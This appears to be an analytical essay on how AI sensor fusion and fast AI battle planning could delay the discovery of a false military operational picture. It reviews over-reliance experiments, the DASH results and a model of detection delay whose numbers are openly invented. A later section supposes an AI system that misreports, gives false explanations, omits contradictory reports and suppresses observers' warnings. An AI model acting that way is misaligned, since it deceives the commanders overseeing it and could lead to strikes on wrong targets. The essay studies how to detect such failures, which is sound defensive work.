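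Telling people to distrust the AI would have made them less accurate. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. All the groups did worse than the AI alone, and were right between 61.8 and 66.9 per cent of the time, depending on what they saw.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice lowered non-experts' accuracy on an art task from 51 to 34 per cent, and professionals' accuracy on a dermatology task from 51 to 44 per cent. The tasks differed too much to attribute the professionals' smaller drop to expertise. In the art task, people who did better against misleading advice tended to score lower when the AI was right (correlation −0.42). Some of them may have been ignoring the AI altogether, which would protect them from its errors but also deprive them of its help.

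People seem to find it hard to tell when to reject an AI's suggestion. In one test in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. The questions came from a low-confidence set on which the AI was wrong more often than right, so these rates may not apply to a system that is rarely wrong.

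Unlike the car buyers, watch officers can label a track "unknown", but AI advice may make them reluctant to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it and got fewer right. On a common operational picture, a similar effect would lead officers to relabel unknown tracks as friendly or hostile without new sensor evidence.

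Military training may make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each person identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6 per cent).

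Part of the difference may come from skill at the task. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and civilians only 52 per cent, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment tested only whether people act on wrong advice, not whether they would notice an aircraft that the AI had failed to report, and a false picture may depend on such omissions.

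A more promising approach is to have people judge the evidence before they see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for keeping human and AI judgements independent and combining them afterwards, which improved accuracy. An officer could label a track from the radar data before seeing the AI's label. A ship's crew could do this for the few tracks they are about to shoot at, though not for a thousand.

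It also helps if checking is easy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the AI's answer took little effort compared with solving the problem alone. A link to the original radar plot gives the officer something to check, while a paragraph explaining why a track is hostile may only add more text to believe.

### Faster plans and later warnings

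Once somebody has judged the picture false, the warning has to reach the people acting on it. AI can make this more urgent by speeding up their work. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which AI tools and human staff planned simulated operations. In the second experiment, the AI tools produced plans about 400 times as fast as the staff: ten in about eight seconds, compared with three in about 16 minutes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

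Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. A general involved in the experiment described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It says that the software was as accurate as people and that one adjustment would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

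The AI did better in the third experiment. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools needed less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of people's. The simulation did not fully include weather, which the organisers introduced by hand, so the 97 per cent is weak evidence that the sensor problem had gone away. A plan based on a false track can also pass every test of fuel, timing and route and still send aircraft to attack something that isn't there, but the published accounts describe no run in which the planners received a false track.

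Slow planning leaves time for contradictory reports to arrive. During the 19 minutes that a human staff spends on a plan, another radar may lose the track or a patrol may report an empty road. When the plan is ready in under a minute, those reports may arrive after the order has gone out. The Federation of American Scientists warns more generally that subtle manipulation or model failure inside a military workflow "can propagate quickly".

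Waiting for confirmation is also risky, because a real missile gets closer in the meantime. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, a statement issued at the end of the Fort Irwin exercise, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk was failing to move fast enough. His point applies much more to an approaching missile than to a fixed building.

A common data layer can also speed up corrections. If it keeps a full log, it could withdraw a false track from every tablet and alert the units acting on it within seconds, while a chain of radio calls might take half an hour. This only works for units that are connected, and Axios reports that some soldiers at Fort Irwin temporarily lost access to parts of the platform.

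### An illustrative model of the delay

A simple model shows how much these effects might matter. All its numbers are invented. Suppose several checks could expose a false picture, such as a satellite image, a patrol, a call to a ship and a comparison with another radar. Each has a constant chance per hour of succeeding, they work independently, and the first success ends the wait. Then:

average time to notice = 1 ÷ (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃ + ...)

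Each T is the average time one check would take alone. Four checks that average 8 hours each give 1 ÷ (4/8), or 2 hours.

Suppose that three of the four checks come to depend on the fused output. The patrol follows a route planned from the fused map, the image analyst starts from the AI's label, and the ship displays the same shared track. If the output is false, those three no longer expose it. Only one independent check remains, so the average time to notice rises to 8 hours.

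An AI monitor could more than make up for this. If it works from its own sensors and takes an hour on average to notice the corruption, the overall average falls to 1 ÷ (1/8 + 1/1) hours, or about 53 minutes. If it receives the same false data as the fusion system, the average stays at 8 hours.

Some faults will pass every check. Suppose this happens in 10 per cent of cases and people then take 200 hours on average to notice, perhaps because they must wait for an outsider to contradict the picture. The overall average becomes 0.9 × 0.89 hours + 0.1 × 200 hours, or about 21 hours.

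| Checks that work | Average time to notice | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent checks | 2 hours | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| One independent check | 8 hours | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| One independent check and an independent monitor | 53 minutes | 37 minutes |
| One independent check and a monitor fed the false data | 8 hours | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| One independent check and an independent monitor, but all fail together in 10% of cases | 21 hours | 43 minutes |

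The median in the last row is the time by which people have noticed half of the false pictures. The shared faults add only six minutes to it, but they make the average more than 20 times as long. One false picture in twenty lasts more than about 139 hours, or nearly six days.

A headquarters could easily miss this in testing, because an exercise with ten false pictures would have a 35 per cent chance of including no shared fault. Its results would then suggest that people notice a false picture within an hour.

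In this model, making the monitor ten times faster, so that it averages 6 minutes, would cut the overall average time to notice by about 43 minutes. Halving the share of faults that defeat every check, from 10 to 5 per cent, would cut it by about 10 hours. On these numbers, giving the monitor a separate source of data would help much more than giving it a faster computer.

A staff can notice a false picture sooner and still do more harm if it issues orders faster. If it issues 3 orders an hour and takes 2 hours to notice, it issues 6 orders based on the false picture. If AI planning raises the rate to 30 an hour and the monitor cuts the delay to 53 minutes, it issues about 27.

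Real checks are less regular than the model assumes. A satellite passes at fixed times, a patrol reports when it gets back, and an officer may disbelieve the first check that succeeds. The model also leaves out the time needed to pass on the warning. It helps show which changes matter most, but it can't predict how long any real headquarters would take.

### Bad data, AI errors and AI that misreports

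How long a false picture lasts also depends on what made it false. An AI system may correctly process bad data, such as a spoofed ship position or an outdated building record. In that case, checking the AI's reasoning won't expose the error, so someone has to check the source of the data.

An AI monitor can also inherit bad data if it accepts another system's assurance that the data is sound. *Trusting the Tool* examines a similar problem in software security by testing whether a language model that looks for flaws relies too much on another analysis tool's assurances. It tries remedies developed for people, such as stating where the evidence came from and making the model commit to a judgement before it sees the tool's. A monitor on a command network could likewise assess the raw reports before it reads the fused track.

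AI can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct data. It might merge two ships into one, or mention a battalion in a summary that appears in none of the reports. Anyone who compares the output with the reports can find such an error, and a separately built system may not make the same one. But it is hard to know when to compare, because AI errors now tend to look plausible rather than obviously wrong, as Kahn and colleagues note. According to Henley, the Air Force saw no invented outputs of this kind in its third DASH experiment, though a week or so of planning trials is a short test for rare errors.

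An AI system might also misreport, giving a different answer from the one its data supports. An intruder could have altered the system, or training could have given it a goal that false reports serve. Asking it to explain itself is then a poor check, because it could give a false explanation, leave out a contradictory report, or give a false source for a track. A useful check has to reach people by a route the system doesn't control, such as a direct line from a radar or a voice call from a pilot.

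Even a capable system would struggle to maintain a large false picture, because people act on what it shows. If the map shows an enemy column on a road, somebody will send a patrol or an aircraft and find the road empty. The system would then have to explain the missing column in a way that also fits what other units can see. Friendly troops know their own positions, pilots can look out of their windows, allies have their own radars, commercial satellites take pictures every day, and journalists and residents post what they see. In 2021 a harbour webcam was enough to disprove a false report of a voyage by HMS Defender.

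Suppose 20 people who could contradict a false picture each have a 10 per cent chance per day of noticing the conflict and getting a report through. If they act independently, the false picture has a 12 per cent chance of lasting one day and about a 1.5 per cent chance of lasting two. But if all their reports pass through the system that is misreporting, it may be able to suppress them all, in which case the number of observers makes no difference.

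Contact with the world is also less likely to expose small falsehoods. If one building is mislabeled or one boat is missing from the picture, people may see nothing that contradicts it until a missile lands or the boat attacks. A US database listed the school at Minab as a military site for years, although the school was visible to satellites and nobody was trying to hide it. People can also interpret what they see to fit a false picture. A pilot off Havana reported seeing a fighter that existed only on radar, and the officers of the Royal Majesty misidentified a buoy to fit the position on their display. A false picture that changes little and matches expectations could therefore last much longer than one that shows an invented army.

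It is not known how much longer people take to notice corrupted data when AI fuses the sensor data. None of the incidents in the earlier sections involved an AI system known to have misreported its own data, so they don't show how long noticing takes in that case. The experiments on AI advice recorded whether people accepted a wrong answer to a single question, not how long a group would keep believing a false picture as new evidence came in. The public accounts of NGC2 and DASH report planning times and connection problems, but no time to notice a false track.

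An exercise could supply some of these numbers. The organisers would insert false tracks at recorded times, without telling the staff which day to expect them, and compare staffs that use AI fusion with staffs that don't. They would record when the first contradictory evidence arrived, when someone saw it, when that person judged the picture false and when the last unit stopped acting on it. Some of the false tracks would have to appear in several sources at once, and the exercise would have to run for days to measure long delays.
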